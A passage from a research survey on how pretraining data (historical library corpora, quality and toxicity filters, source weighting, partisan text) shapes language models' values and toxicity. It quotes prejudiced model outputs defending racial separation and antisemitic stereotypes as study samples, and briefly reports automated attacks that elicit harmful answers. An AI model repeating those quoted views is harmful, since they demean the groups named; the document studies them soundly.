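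The team asked the model for a one-word judgement, then put that word into the sentence and asked for the reason. They did this 25 times per item, recorded which side the model's answers favoured more often, and chose one clear completion to represent that side. In Talkie's completions, the death penalty for murder was "justifiable" because the crime is so dreadful "that it cannot be too severely punished". Spanking a misbehaving child was "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse", and marriage between people of different races was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

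Talkie's answers to the spanking question were split between the two sides across repeated draws, as they were on euthanasia, so the quoted sentence shows only one of the two positions it gave. Someone who asked once in a chat window could easily come away with the opposite impression of its views.

GPT-5.5, the modern model in the study, took the opposite side from Talkie on ten of the 12 items. The items were contested ones on which opinion had often moved, so this result exaggerates how far the two models disagree in general. GPT-5.5 also declined to take a side in 94 of 300 initial draws, after which the team restricted it to two options. Yakura and colleagues warn that the models differ in size, training, style and capability as well as in date, and they attribute their results to all these differences together. Talkie's web-trained twin would allow a closer comparison, which they leave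 to a later study. Their paper is also inconsistent about which version of Talkie they used. One appendix describes a model with no instruction tuning, and another describes an instruction-tuned model, whose answers would reflect Claude's influence.

An appendix compares Talkie's majority verdicts with public responses to Gallup polls. They agree on five of the eight Gallup items, or five of seven excluding abortion, where the poll question concerned a specific case. This is weak support for treating Talkie as a guide to period opinion, since random guessing between two answers would produce at least five matches out of eight about a third of the time. The three mismatches are also hard to interpret. Gallup began polling in 1935, so the comparison uses opinion from up to 39 years after Talkie's cutoff, and public attitudes may have changed. Yakura and colleagues therefore treat agreement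 as evidence about the model's voice and do not claim that it shows what people believed in 1930.

In the main experiment, 240 people in the United States and Britain talked to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and tried to predict the model's verdicts. Those who talked to Talkie lowered their estimate of how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while the GPT-5.5 group's estimate fell from 5.54 to 5.39.

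### Antisemitism in a Polish model

In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) built a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, mostly periodicals. The Jagiellonian Digital Library supplied nearly four fifths of it. Kocur trained three small models on this text, the largest with 349 million parameters, and reported their prejudices with unusual care.

The two larger models continued a period prompt meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia" as a newspaper column. The 107-million-parameter model produced a stereotype of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The largest model adopted the tone of a demographic study and made up contradictory numbers, placing 700,000 foreign Jews in a province whose total Jewish population it gave, three lines away, as 82,000. A toxicity classifier that responds to insults might well fail to flag the second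 sample.

The prompt had named the topic, however, in a way that invited hostility, so Kocur also gave the largest model 2,577 neutral openings from documents that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. The screen flagged 320 of the continuations (12.4%) for mentioning such a group. Kocur read 32 of these, in random order, and judged three prejudiced. That implies a rate of roughly 1% of all continuations, but with so few readings the true rate could be several times higher or lower. When five current language models judged a slightly earlier set of continuations by the same written criterion, their rates differed by a factor of 6.3, so automatic judges are evidently not ready to replace hand reading.

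These figures show that the model's prejudice is easy to draw out but does not appear in every paragraph it writes. They don't show whether library text made the model more prejudiced than web text would have, because Kocur compared it with two modern Polish models on vocabulary and spelling but ran the prejudice screen only on the historical models. The modern models might mention ethnic groups less often or with less hostility, or they might do neither.

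Kocur also reports that the largest model, when prompted about the fall of the Berlin Wall, gave the date as 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It treated Poland's entry into the European Union as a dynastic union of 1669. Like Talkie's confusion about pregnancy, these answers show that a historical model can fluently answer a different question from the one the researcher meant. Its questionnaire answers about same-sex marriage or nuclear weapons would therefore be worth very little without a check on how it interpreted those terms.

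### An untried test of values

Talkie's builders released its web-trained twin "for controlled comparisons between vintage and modern models", according to the talkie page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. No study has turned up that asks both models the same moral, political or social questions.

The nearest test measures historical fit. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has 866 questions based on 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. For models whose probabilities can be inspected, it checks whether the model gives a genuine period answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones. The table shows the results for the two base models.

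| Measure | Talkie | Web-trained twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in period text | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Writing from a given viewpoint, or for a given character | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |
| Overall error (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.1574 | 0.1627 |

The training text clearly changed the probabilities each model assigns to text. This doesn't establish a change in values, because a web-trained model assigns low probability to long answers in old-fashioned prose, whatever opinion they express. Underwood and colleagues note that modern models can score below chance for this reason. Perplexity has a similar weakness as a measure of political leaning.

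The second row of the table comes closest to measuring outlook. One question is how important Macaulay, the British politician and historian, was to Western education in India, and the correct answer is the one Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, would have given in 1922. One of the wrong answers is a passage from an 1882 British colonial commission, also a historical text, that takes the opposite view. Each question in the benchmark has three to seven wrong answers, so guessing would score around 12 to 25%, and Talkie's 24.9% is little or no better than that. Talkie has learned how people wrote in the period but is poor at telling their viewpoints apart, which is consistent with training on a century of writers who disagreed with each other.

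Frontier models do better at producing period opinions on request. When models wrote their own answers to questions of this type, GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4 and the chat version of Talkie scored 32.9. Web training evidently doesn't prevent a model from voicing the views of 1900. A historical corpus is more likely to change a model's default views, which it expresses when nobody has specified a view.

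A values test on the pair would therefore have to leave the speaker unspecified, use the base models, and draw many answers in both modern and period wording. Even then, each model was trained only once, so no one knows how much two runs on the same text would differ, and nobody outside the team can easily find out. This would hardly matter for large and consistent contrasts, such as the one that Yakura and colleagues found between Talkie and GPT-5.5 on most of their items, but variation between runs could account for a small one.

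A larger Talkie would also help, since its answers should be more consistent. In April 2026 the team was training a GPT-3-level model and hoped to release it that summer. No such release is known.

### Period or institution

Models trained only on historical library and archive text defend racial separation and repeat antisemitic stereotypes, even though publishers selected most of that text and libraries selected it again. This suggests that institutional selection does not, by itself, select for present-day values. Research libraries acquire books because someone may need to consult them, and a library that kept only the opinions its staff approved of would be of little use to a historian of prejudice.

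One objection is that Talkie's faults come from the age of its training text, not from how institutions selected it. A librarian in 1905 could acquire only what people had written by then, and a model trained on a 1905 web, had one existed, might have been worse. Modern publishers and archives choose from modern writing. If the objection is right, Talkie is evidence about what the early twentieth century was like, but not about whether a licensed collection of recent books would produce a better-behaved model than FineWeb.

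The reply is correct as far as it goes. Talkie and its twin differ in the period, genre and transcription quality of their training text, and in whether it includes text about AI, so comparing them does not isolate the library's contribution. But the reply undermines the position of the people most likely to make it. If the date of a text explains the model's values, the fact that a library held the text explains little, and a developer cannot expect better behaviour just because a corpus is institutional. Date and library origin are also hard to separate in practice. The library collections that anyone may use freely are mostly old, so a developer who adds a million free library books to improve a model's character will mostly be adding nineteenth-century text.

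Ranke-4B offers one way to separate the effects of period and institution. If its answers on a topic such as married women's work shift between the 1913 model and the 1946 model while the kinds of source stay much the same, the period caused the shift. Yakura and colleagues recommend staggered cutoffs for this reason. The shift would probably understate the effect of period, since the 1946 model can also learn from everything printed before 1913. The opposite experiment would train separate models on text from the same decade but different institutions, such as library books for one and court testimony for the other.

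Historians also object to the reply, because these corpora do not represent everyone who lived in the period. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack argue that Talkie's text, like most Western archives, is probably dominated by white, male and elite writers. Much of what people said was never printed, libraries have not digitised much of what was, and most scanned handwriting has not been transcribed. When Polay, Farr and Jack asked the chat model whether it would let a black professor teach its child, it answered that it would not, because "Black and white should be kept separate". Many black professors and parents alive in 1930 would have answered differently, but their writing makes up much less of what survives in print.

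If this is right, institutions shaped the model's values by deciding whose version of the period it learned, and the pure-period explanation is incomplete. Other researchers accept the premise. Underwood and colleagues say that published writing disproportionately reflects elite experience, and Yakura and colleagues describe Talkie as an extension of what people wrote and preserved. Luo and colleagues claim only that their own model represents "one possible 1913 worldview."

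The objection has little evidence to show how much difference the selection made. One screenshot can't show that a broader archive would have produced a different answer. Polay and colleagues also had to infer what the corpus contained, because the team had not released it. (Willison, in *Introducing talkie*, quotes Levine as promising to share the data if possible, or at least the scripts to reproduce it.) It is also unclear which way an elite bias would push each answer. Educated authors may have been more liberal than their neighbours about some things and less so about others, and there are no Gallup polls from before 1935 to check this against.

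Polay and colleagues acknowledge that the ephemeral and multilingual sources for a fuller archive do not yet exist in machine-readable form, so an alternative to Talkie cannot yet be trained on them. A smaller experiment is possible with the kinds of neglected perspectives that Underwood and colleagues found for their benchmark, which included women authors, a memoir by a formerly enslaved man, and English-language books from publishers in India, Ireland, China and Japan. Someone could continue training one copy of Talkie's base model on a collection of such texts and a second copy on an equal amount of ordinary library text from the same decades, then give both the 12 unfinished sentences. Because the period would be the same for both copies, a consistent difference in their answers would have to come from who wrote the texts or what those writers chose to write about.

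## How quality and toxicity filters change behaviour

Developers often use books, encyclopedias and newspapers to build the filters they apply to web text. A model trained on filtered web text may therefore have learned from pages that a filter picked because they resemble institutional writing. This complicates any comparison between the two kinds of corpus, since part of an effect that seems to come from the source of the text may come from the filter.

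### How a classifier filter works

A developer chooses reference texts as examples of good writing and collects random web pages as examples of everything else. A classifier then learns to tell the two groups apart, often just from their words and short phrases. It gives every crawled page a score, say between 0 and 1, for how much the page resembles the reference texts. The developer keeps only the pages that score above a chosen threshold.

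OpenAI used a quality classifier to filter the web text for GPT-3, its 2020 model. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description. They trained it to distinguish reference texts from 240 million words of random Common Crawl text. The reference texts were 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and OpenWebText, which gathers pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The rebuilt classifier sorted new text into the right group about 92% of the time. Even OpenWebText leans towards institutions, because its most common sites include the BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the New York Times.

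Suppose a crawl holds 1,000 pages, 200 from museum websites and 800 from hobby forums. If the classifier learned from an encyclopedia, museum pages will tend to score higher, so a threshold will tend to keep a larger share of them than of the forum pages.

| Threshold | Museum pages kept | Forum pages kept | Museums' share of the remaining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 190 | 560 | 25% |
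| 0.5 | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 25 | 80% |

A cutoff of 0.8 removes half the museum pages but quadruples their share of the corpus. The 25 remaining forum pages are probably unusually long and impersonal, without the jokes and quarrels that fill the other 775. Even if the developer only wanted to remove spam, the training data now contains far less of how people talk to each other.

FineWeb-Edu, a widely used subset of FineWeb, selects pages using a language model's ratings of their educational value instead of using an encyclopedia as the standard. According to *SmolLM2* (2025), which describes a small model trained on web data of this kind, Llama 3 rated pages and a classifier learned to reproduce the ratings. The classifier scores each page from 0 to 5, and *DAiSy* (2026) gives the cutoff as 3.

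The SmolLM2 team also trained test models on 350 billion tokens each of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, another filtered web corpus. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on tests of school subjects, and the DCLM model did better on two tests of common sense, including HellaSwag. The Common Pile's Comma model also scored lower on HellaSwag than the web-trained models it was compared with. Evidently, a change of filter alone can produce that sort of gap between two web corpora.

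"Quality" is a technical term in this field. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines it as a classifier's predicted usefulness for pretraining, which is a stand-in for benchmark scores. A page can be rated high quality and still be false or cruel. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the examples used to train a quality classifier reflect the values of the developers who choose them.

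Toxicity filters work like quality filters, except that the classifier learns from examples of insults, threats and obscenity, and the developer drops the pages that score above the threshold rather than keeping them. Some developers use a list of banned words instead of a classifier.

### Whose writing passes

Gururangan and colleagues ran their rebuilt GPT-3 filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. School papers were useful because the team could match each one to census data on its area. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and an article about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by about five points.

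Papers from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas also scored higher, though each effect was modest when the team controlled for the others. A doubling of local house prices was associated with a gain of about one point, as was a 17-percentage-point rise in the share of adults with degrees. Together, the demographic factors explained about 14% of the variation between schools. Papers from Democratic-leaning counties also scored higher in the raw correlations.

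The filter's scores had little to do with other measures of quality. Articles from unreliable news outlets scored as well as those from reliable ones. Among essays from an English proficiency exam, the question a candidate answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's mark did. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. The news result matters most here because it means this type of filter can make a corpus read more like a newspaper without making it more accurate.

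That filter dates from 2020, and outsiders would have trouble repeating the study on a current one. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers no longer release their filtering code or its results. They tested seven filters they could reproduce. The five aimed at harmful language mostly removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. For example, a list of sexual words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among Western women, the occupation that this list and the other harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor, so some of the difference comes from the filters removing what they were meant to remove.

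Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined four such filters in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, the list of sexual words caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the ones the filters flagged. That figure probably overstates the error rate, because the team deliberately picked many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found that most of the automated filters they examined were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language. African American Language made up as little as 0.007% of the documents in one corpus.

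These findings describe text, and any conclusion about a model's views is a guess. A model trained on fewer sentences about transgender people might write about them less accurately, or less often, or with less hostility if many of the missing sentences were hostile. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, says the field still needs causal studies connecting training choices to how appropriately a model treats different cultures.

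### The trade-off between skill and toxic output

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) provided that causal evidence for toxic language in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing the date of the data, the filter or the mix of sources while keeping the rest of the training setup fixed. They started with two standard datasets, C4 and the Pile. C4 comes from a single 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, while the Pile mixes web pages with books, code, court documents and scientific papers.

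The date of the training text had a small effect. On tests tied to particular years, these models scored about 0.4 points lower on average for each year between the training text and the test, and further training on examples from the right period did not fully make up the difference.

To test the filters, Longpre and colleagues measured how well each model answered questions, how well it recognised toxic text after training on labelled examples, and how often the base model produced toxic text. In the last test, the model continued each prompt 25 or 50 times, and Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored the results. The table shows percentage changes from a model trained on unfiltered C4.

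| Filter applied to C4 | Text kept | Question answering | Recognising toxic text | Producing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity filter, mild | 95% | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| Toxicity filter, moderate | 76% | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Toxicity filter, strict | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| Least toxic text removed | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| Quality filter, mild | 91% | +2.5 | −0.1 | +7.3 |
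| Quality filter, strict | 46% | +0.7 | +1.8 | +9.6 |
| Highest-quality text removed | 73% | −3.1 | −0.9 | +9.7 |

The strict toxicity filter halved toxic output, but it also made the model worse at answering questions and at recognising toxic text. Some of this loss may come from having less text to learn from. That can't explain all of it, because the strict quality filter removed even more text and the model still improved.

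In the toxicity experiments, Perspective API both selected the training text and scored the model's output, so its mistakes would make the filter look more effective than it is. For instance, if it marks frank descriptions of medical examinations as toxic, the filter will remove them, the model will write fewer of them, and the toxicity score will fall. The 52% drop therefore partly measures how well the model learned to avoid text that this one classifier marks as toxic.

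Quality filtering had the opposite effect on toxic output, which is awkward for anyone who expects text that resembles books and encyclopedias to produce a more courteous model. Longpre and colleagues had already noticed that the more toxic documents in their corpora scored higher for quality. Stranisci and Hardmeier's results point the same way. They built two filters on the GPT-3 pattern and applied them to web text that mentions named people. The filter based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but over 90% of those that the harm filters had flagged. The one based on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones, so flagged sentences made up about a quarter more of the text after filtering than before. (The harm filters are crude. One of them flags "slave" and "married to", so some of these sentences are probably just history and biography.)

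It is less certain that quality filtering raises toxic output than that toxicity filtering lowers it. The rise depends heavily on one test, which uses prompts about gender, race and religion. The unfiltered C4 baseline scored 3.4 on that test in the quality experiments and 3.9 in the toxicity experiments, and using the higher figure would cut the apparent rise by roughly half. Removing the highest-quality text also made the model more toxic, which a higher share of flagged sentences can't explain. A cautious reading is that quality filtering makes a model more capable but doesn't make it less toxic.

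### Removing books or web pages

Longpre and colleagues also trained nine models on the Pile, each with one kind of source left out, which comes closer to testing provenance. Leaving out books, which made up about 7% of the text, lowered toxic output by 6.2%. Leaving out the general Common Crawl pages, about 27% of the text, lowered it by only 2.1%. Leaving out OpenWebText lowered it by 5.2%, but leaving out Wikipedia raised it by 4.2%.

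Per token, books contributed more to toxic output than web pages did. The books in the Pile include a large pirated collection of commercial titles, along with older classics and some unpublished novels. They scored high on quality but also had the most profanity and sexual content of any source. Editors and publishers had approved most of this text, but characters in novels swear, and Perspective API doesn't distinguish fictional dialogue from real abuse. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether books make a model more hateful.

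Leaving books out of the training data lowered the average question-answering score by 2.7%, and leaving out Common Crawl lowered it by 4.8%, the largest drop. Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers collect more of both. Leaving out court documents and patents, the most institutional part of the Pile, changed toxic output by less than 1%.

All these differences come from single training runs, and the order of the sources could easily change in a second run. On the test about gender, race and religion, for example, the full model scored 4.6 (±0.7) and the model without books scored 4.0 (±0.8). Still, the experiment undermines the idea that a source's reputation predicts its effect. Wikipedia and published books are both standard examples of high-quality text, but removing one increased toxic output and removing the other reduced it.

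### Adding toxic text on purpose

Longpre and colleagues tested base models for toxic output, but most people use models that have gone through post-training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained on more toxic text might be easier to detoxify afterwards.

Their reasoning starts from how a model represents concepts. Inside a model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in this space. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for a concept *i* as

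E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, taken over every other concept j

where v(i) is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. They call this entanglement. A score of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it coincides with one of them. Three concepts spread evenly around a flat plane each score 0.5.

When a developer tries to suppress one concept, entanglement can cause the model to lose others too. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for human anatomy at 0.8, pushing the model ten units away from toxicity also pushes it eight units away from anatomy, and it may start to write badly about medicine. At an overlap of 0.2, the same push moves it only two units away from anatomy.

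Li and colleagues first tested the idea on tiny models that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, those patterns were highly entangled. As the team added examples of them, the entanglement fell towards the average. A corpus with almost no toxic text may likewise leave a model with a representation of toxicity that is poorly separated from other concepts.

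The main experiment used Olmo-1B, a model with about one billion parameters. Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in steps of 5% up to 25%. The totals ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and the team trained each version twice. They then looked for toxicity inside the models by fitting a simple classifier, called a probe, to the activity of each attention head, a small component of the model. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with 25% 4chan text. More important for the next step, that model had more heads from which a probe could read toxicity very accurately.

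The team then tried four ways to detoxify the models. The simplest was to instruct them in the prompt to be respectful. Another, called steering, shifts the activity of the 30 chosen heads away from toxicity while the model writes. The last two, imitation of example answers and preference training on pairs of answers, are ordinary kinds of post-training. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups.

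| Treatment | C4 only | C4 with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Imitation of example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the C4-only model before treatment and less toxic after every treatment. A second set of prompts gave the same pattern in every case. Steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's prediction error from 2.62 to 3.23, a serious decline in performance. Weak steering raised it only to 2.65 and still left the model less toxic than the C4-only model under strong steering, whose error was 2.88. The benefit peaked when around 10% of the training data was 4chan text. With more, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below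 that of the C4-only model.

The strongly steered 4chan model also resisted attack somewhat better. Li and colleagues used an automated method to search for prompts that would make the models give harmful answers. It succeeded 38.5% of the time against the steered 4chan model and 46% against the steered C4 model. Without steering, it succeeded at least 80% of the time against both models.

Longpre and colleagues also found that exposure to toxic text improved recognition of it, so two teams using different models agree on this point. The evidence that better recognition makes toxicity easier to remove comes mainly from Li and colleagues' study. Their probe results count against the possible objection that the model only learned to recognise and avoid the distinctive style of 4chan posts, since the team fitted and tested the probes on ToxiGen, whose statements don't come from 4chan.

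The size of the benefit in practice is harder to judge. After imitation training, where most assistants start, the benefit was under two points on ToxiGen. The 4chan models were also trained on more text in total, and no comparison model was trained on an equal amount of extra harmless text. A developer who releases the base model also gives everyone the more toxic version, with no guarantee that they will reduce its toxicity.

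Results from small models may also not hold for larger ones. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models on 23 differently treated versions of web text. The treatments that worked best for small models sometimes did worse than others in larger ones, and the ranking also changed with the amount of text and computing power available. They measured prediction error, so the finding doesn't directly apply to toxicity. But Li and colleagues' models were trained on less than half a per cent as much text as Olmo 3 was in pretraining, and the best proportion of toxic text for a large model could be very different from 10%, or even zero.

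### Removing knowledge and changing dispositions

A filter's success at removing knowledge from a model is poor evidence that filtering will also change how the model tends to behave. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering hazardous biology text out of pretraining data greatly reduced a model's knowledge of that subject while preserving its general knowledge. Insulting someone takes no specialist knowledge, and a model can learn the words from novels, court reports and histories that no sensible filter would remove. This may be why toxic output remained common after Longpre and colleagues applied a strict toxicity filter. Given a toxic prompt and 25 attempts, the filtered model produced at least one toxic continuation 55% of the time, down from 85% without the filter.

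The same distinction limits Li and colleagues' argument. If a lack of examples always made a subject harder to control, filtering out a whole field of knowledge should make a model harder to align. But *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which removes individual words and fragments instead of whole documents, reports reducing unwanted capabilities without harming alignment. Its filter targeted knowledge, however, and a model may not need to know a subject to learn to decline questions about it.

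Li and colleagues leave other kinds of bad behaviour to future work, and there are reasons to expect different results for some of them. Toxic language is easy to spot from the words alone, and developers have plenty of labelled examples to steer with. Dishonesty is harder to spot, because a fraudulent press release can read like an honest one. Adding a million fraudulent releases to the training data might teach a model to write them without giving it a clear representation of fraud. Text about AI may also work differently, since *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding synthetic text about misaligned AIs made models less aligned.

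Political slant raises a further problem because people disagree about which end of the scale to steer away from. Current toxicity filters may not remove much politically slanted text anyway. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues cite a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreign voters. All four pretraining filters let it through, although three safety classifiers that developers use on finished chatbots flagged it.

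Prejudice in polite language is the hard case in old library text. The Common Corpus filter tends to leave it in while removing open abuse. If Li and colleagues' account applies to prejudice as well as to insults, the model could keep learning prejudiced views from the calm passages without seeing the openly hostile ones that might have helped it to represent prejudice as separate from the rest of nineteenth-century prose.

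## Changing the share of a source in the training mix

Besides filtering the documents within a source, developers choose how much of the training text comes from each source. This choice matters a great deal for libraries because their collections are small compared with the web. If a model is trained on a library's text only once among trillions of other tokens, a test that finds no effect on the model's values may only show that the library's share was too small.

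### The arithmetic of a mix

A source's share of the mix depends on its size and on how many times the model sees it:

share = (tokens in the source × passes) ÷ all tokens seen in training

Suppose a corpus of 1,000 billion tokens includes 20 billion from a library. If developers train a model on everything once, the library text is 2% of the mix. If they train it on the library text four times and the rest once, the library text makes up 80 billion of 1,060 billion tokens, or about 7.5%. Developers call this upweighting.

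The library's share falls again when a bigger model is trained on more web text, because the library has no more books to add. Its 20 billion tokens, seen once, would make up 0.2% of a run of 10 trillion. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes this dilution as a general problem for small, high-quality sources. It cites earlier work in which models learned the facts in such a source only once its share passed a threshold, and further training below the threshold didn't help.

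Harvard's newspaper collection, with 16.3 billion tokens, would be about 0.3% of a pretraining run the size of Olmo 3's. Reaching 5% would take 18 passes. The alternative is to save the collection for midtraining, where a single pass would make up 16% of a 100-billion-token mix. Some developers combine repetition with a late stage on different text. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes four passes over about 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text, followed by a stage heavy in instructions, code and synthetic reasoning.

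### What repetition costs

A model that sees the same text too often overfits, meaning it starts to memorise the exact wording and gets worse at predicting new text of the same kind. A common rule of thumb allows about four passes over the text, but it comes from experiments that repeated an entire corpus. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained more than 2,000 small models on mixes in which only one scarce source repeated. The fresh text around it delayed overfitting, and the best number of passes rose as high as 15 to 20.

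Each pass is still worth less than the one before. Sedova and colleagues estimate how much fresh text a repeated source is worth as

D × (1 + c × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/c)))

where D is the number of tokens in the source, r is the number of passes, and c is a constant that they fit to their experiments. Taking c as 5 for illustration, four passes over 20 billion library tokens are worth about 65 billion fresh tokens instead of 80 billion. Twenty passes are worth about 118 billion instead of 400 billion, and no number of passes can exceed 120 billion.

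Li, Gu and colleagues found much lower limits on repetition. Their models predicted new text best after three or four passes over Wikipedia or medical writing, and after five or six over mathematics. In a separate comparison, they kept Wikipedia's share of the mix constant and replaced fresh articles with repeated ones. Two passes did little harm, but more repetition made the model clearly worse at predicting new articles. The repeated source generally made up more of the mix than in Sedova and colleagues' experiments, which may explain some of the disagreement. Neither team tested library books.

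Repetition is also riskier late in training. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the model towards the end, and Li, Gu and colleagues found that overfitting began after fewer passes when the adjustments started shrinking earlier. They suggest that a model fits repeated text more closely when the adjustments are small. Developers who save a library collection for midtraining may therefore be able to repeat it only a few times before the model overfits.

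Developers sometimes do better by being less selective about training data. When Sedova and colleagues compared the top 1% of web pages by quality score with the top 10%, the broader set gave better results over a long training run because it needed less repetition. Poolside had the same problem at full scale with its Laguna models. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) lists "excessive repetition in high-value subsets" among the faults of an early mix, and the developers responded by including more web text. The need to limit repetition works against small curated collections, even when their quality is high.

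All these studies measure how well a model predicts text. They don't establish how many passes over a source it takes to change a model's opinions, which could be fewer or more than the number that best teaches it to predict that source.

### How developers choose the weights

Developers once set the shares by intuition or by trial and error. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, introduced an automatic method that illustrates what such methods reward. They first trained a small reference model on the Pile in its usual proportions. They then trained a second model of the same size and kept comparing the two on each source:

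excess loss = second model's prediction error − reference model's prediction error

Suppose the reference model's errors are 2.0 on court opinions and 3.0 on web pages, and the second model's are 2.1 and 3.4. The excess is 0.1 for court opinions and 0.4 for web pages, so the program gives web pages more weight. Xie and colleagues averaged the weights over the run and used them to train a model about 30 times larger. The larger model scored 6.5 percentage points higher on question-answering and word-prediction tests than a model trained on the usual mix.

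The table shows some of the changes. (Shares depend on how a team counts tokens, so they differ between accounts of the Pile.)

| Source in the Pile | Usual share | DoReMi's share |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Commercial books | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| Full biomedical papers | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| Patents | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| Court opinions | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Philosophy papers | 0.3% | 2.7% |
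| European Parliament proceedings | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Court opinions and patents fell from about 8% of the mix to less than 1%, yet the final model predicted both better than the ordinary model did. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable text and gains little from very unpredictable text. The weights are also unstable, since the method favoured OpenWebText over general web pages when the second model was larger. These numbers do not measure whether a source is worth having, let alone whether it would make a model more decent.

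A newer method set the mix for Olmo 3. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, train many tiny models on different mixes and measure how much probability each gives to the right answers on 52 tasks in mathematics, programming and question answering. They fit an equation for each task that predicts the score from the mix, then solve for the mix with the best predicted average. For a corpus divided into 24 topics, they recommend at least 75 tiny models. They also limit repetition:

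share ≤ (passes allowed × tokens in the source) ÷ all tokens seen in training

If a training run can use each text at most four times, a library collection of 20 billion tokens can make up at most 8% of a run of 1 trillion. When Chen and colleagues relaxed this limit on repetition, the share of pages about software rose and the share about literature fell. They infer that literature had mostly been filling space left by a shortage of more useful text. They judged usefulness only by the 52 tasks, so the method doesn't account for how literature affects a model's outlook.

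*LinMix* (2026), a newer method, also fits its mix to measures such as prediction error. Small trial runs create another problem for scarce sources. A tiny model trained on three billion tokens cannot get through a 20-billion-token library collection even once, while the full model may train on it several times. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) identifies this difference as one reason mixture experiments fail to scale up.

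A developer could add a test of values to the 52 tasks and use the same procedure to optimise for it. But a model with 30 million parameters, the size Chen and colleagues use, is probably too weak to give consistent answers about politics or honesty. For now, any change that upweighting makes to a model's worldview is a side effect of optimising for other tasks.

### Partisan news and forums

A few researchers have added one source to a model's training and then measured the model's politics. When Longpre and colleagues removed sources, they measured toxic output instead. The best-known early example of adding a source is Feng, Park and colleagues' *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They assembled six collections of similar size: news from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets, and Reddit posts from left-wing, non-political and right-wing forums. They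 used a classifier to remove posts and articles that looked hateful, then continued pretraining two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each collection separately.

They scored the models with the same 62-proposition politics test that Röttger and colleagues later found to be very sensitive to how researchers ask the questions. The test gives one score for social views and one for economic views, each from −10 to 10, with higher numbers further to the right. RoBERTa fills in missing words, so the team gave it each proposition followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose".

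Training on left-wing or right-wing text generally moved the models in the same political direction as the text. The largest change came from left-wing Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most changes were much smaller. The table gives RoBERTa's average change by type of source.

| Text added to RoBERTa | Average change in social score | Average change in economic score |
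|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| News articles | 0.64 | 0.90 |

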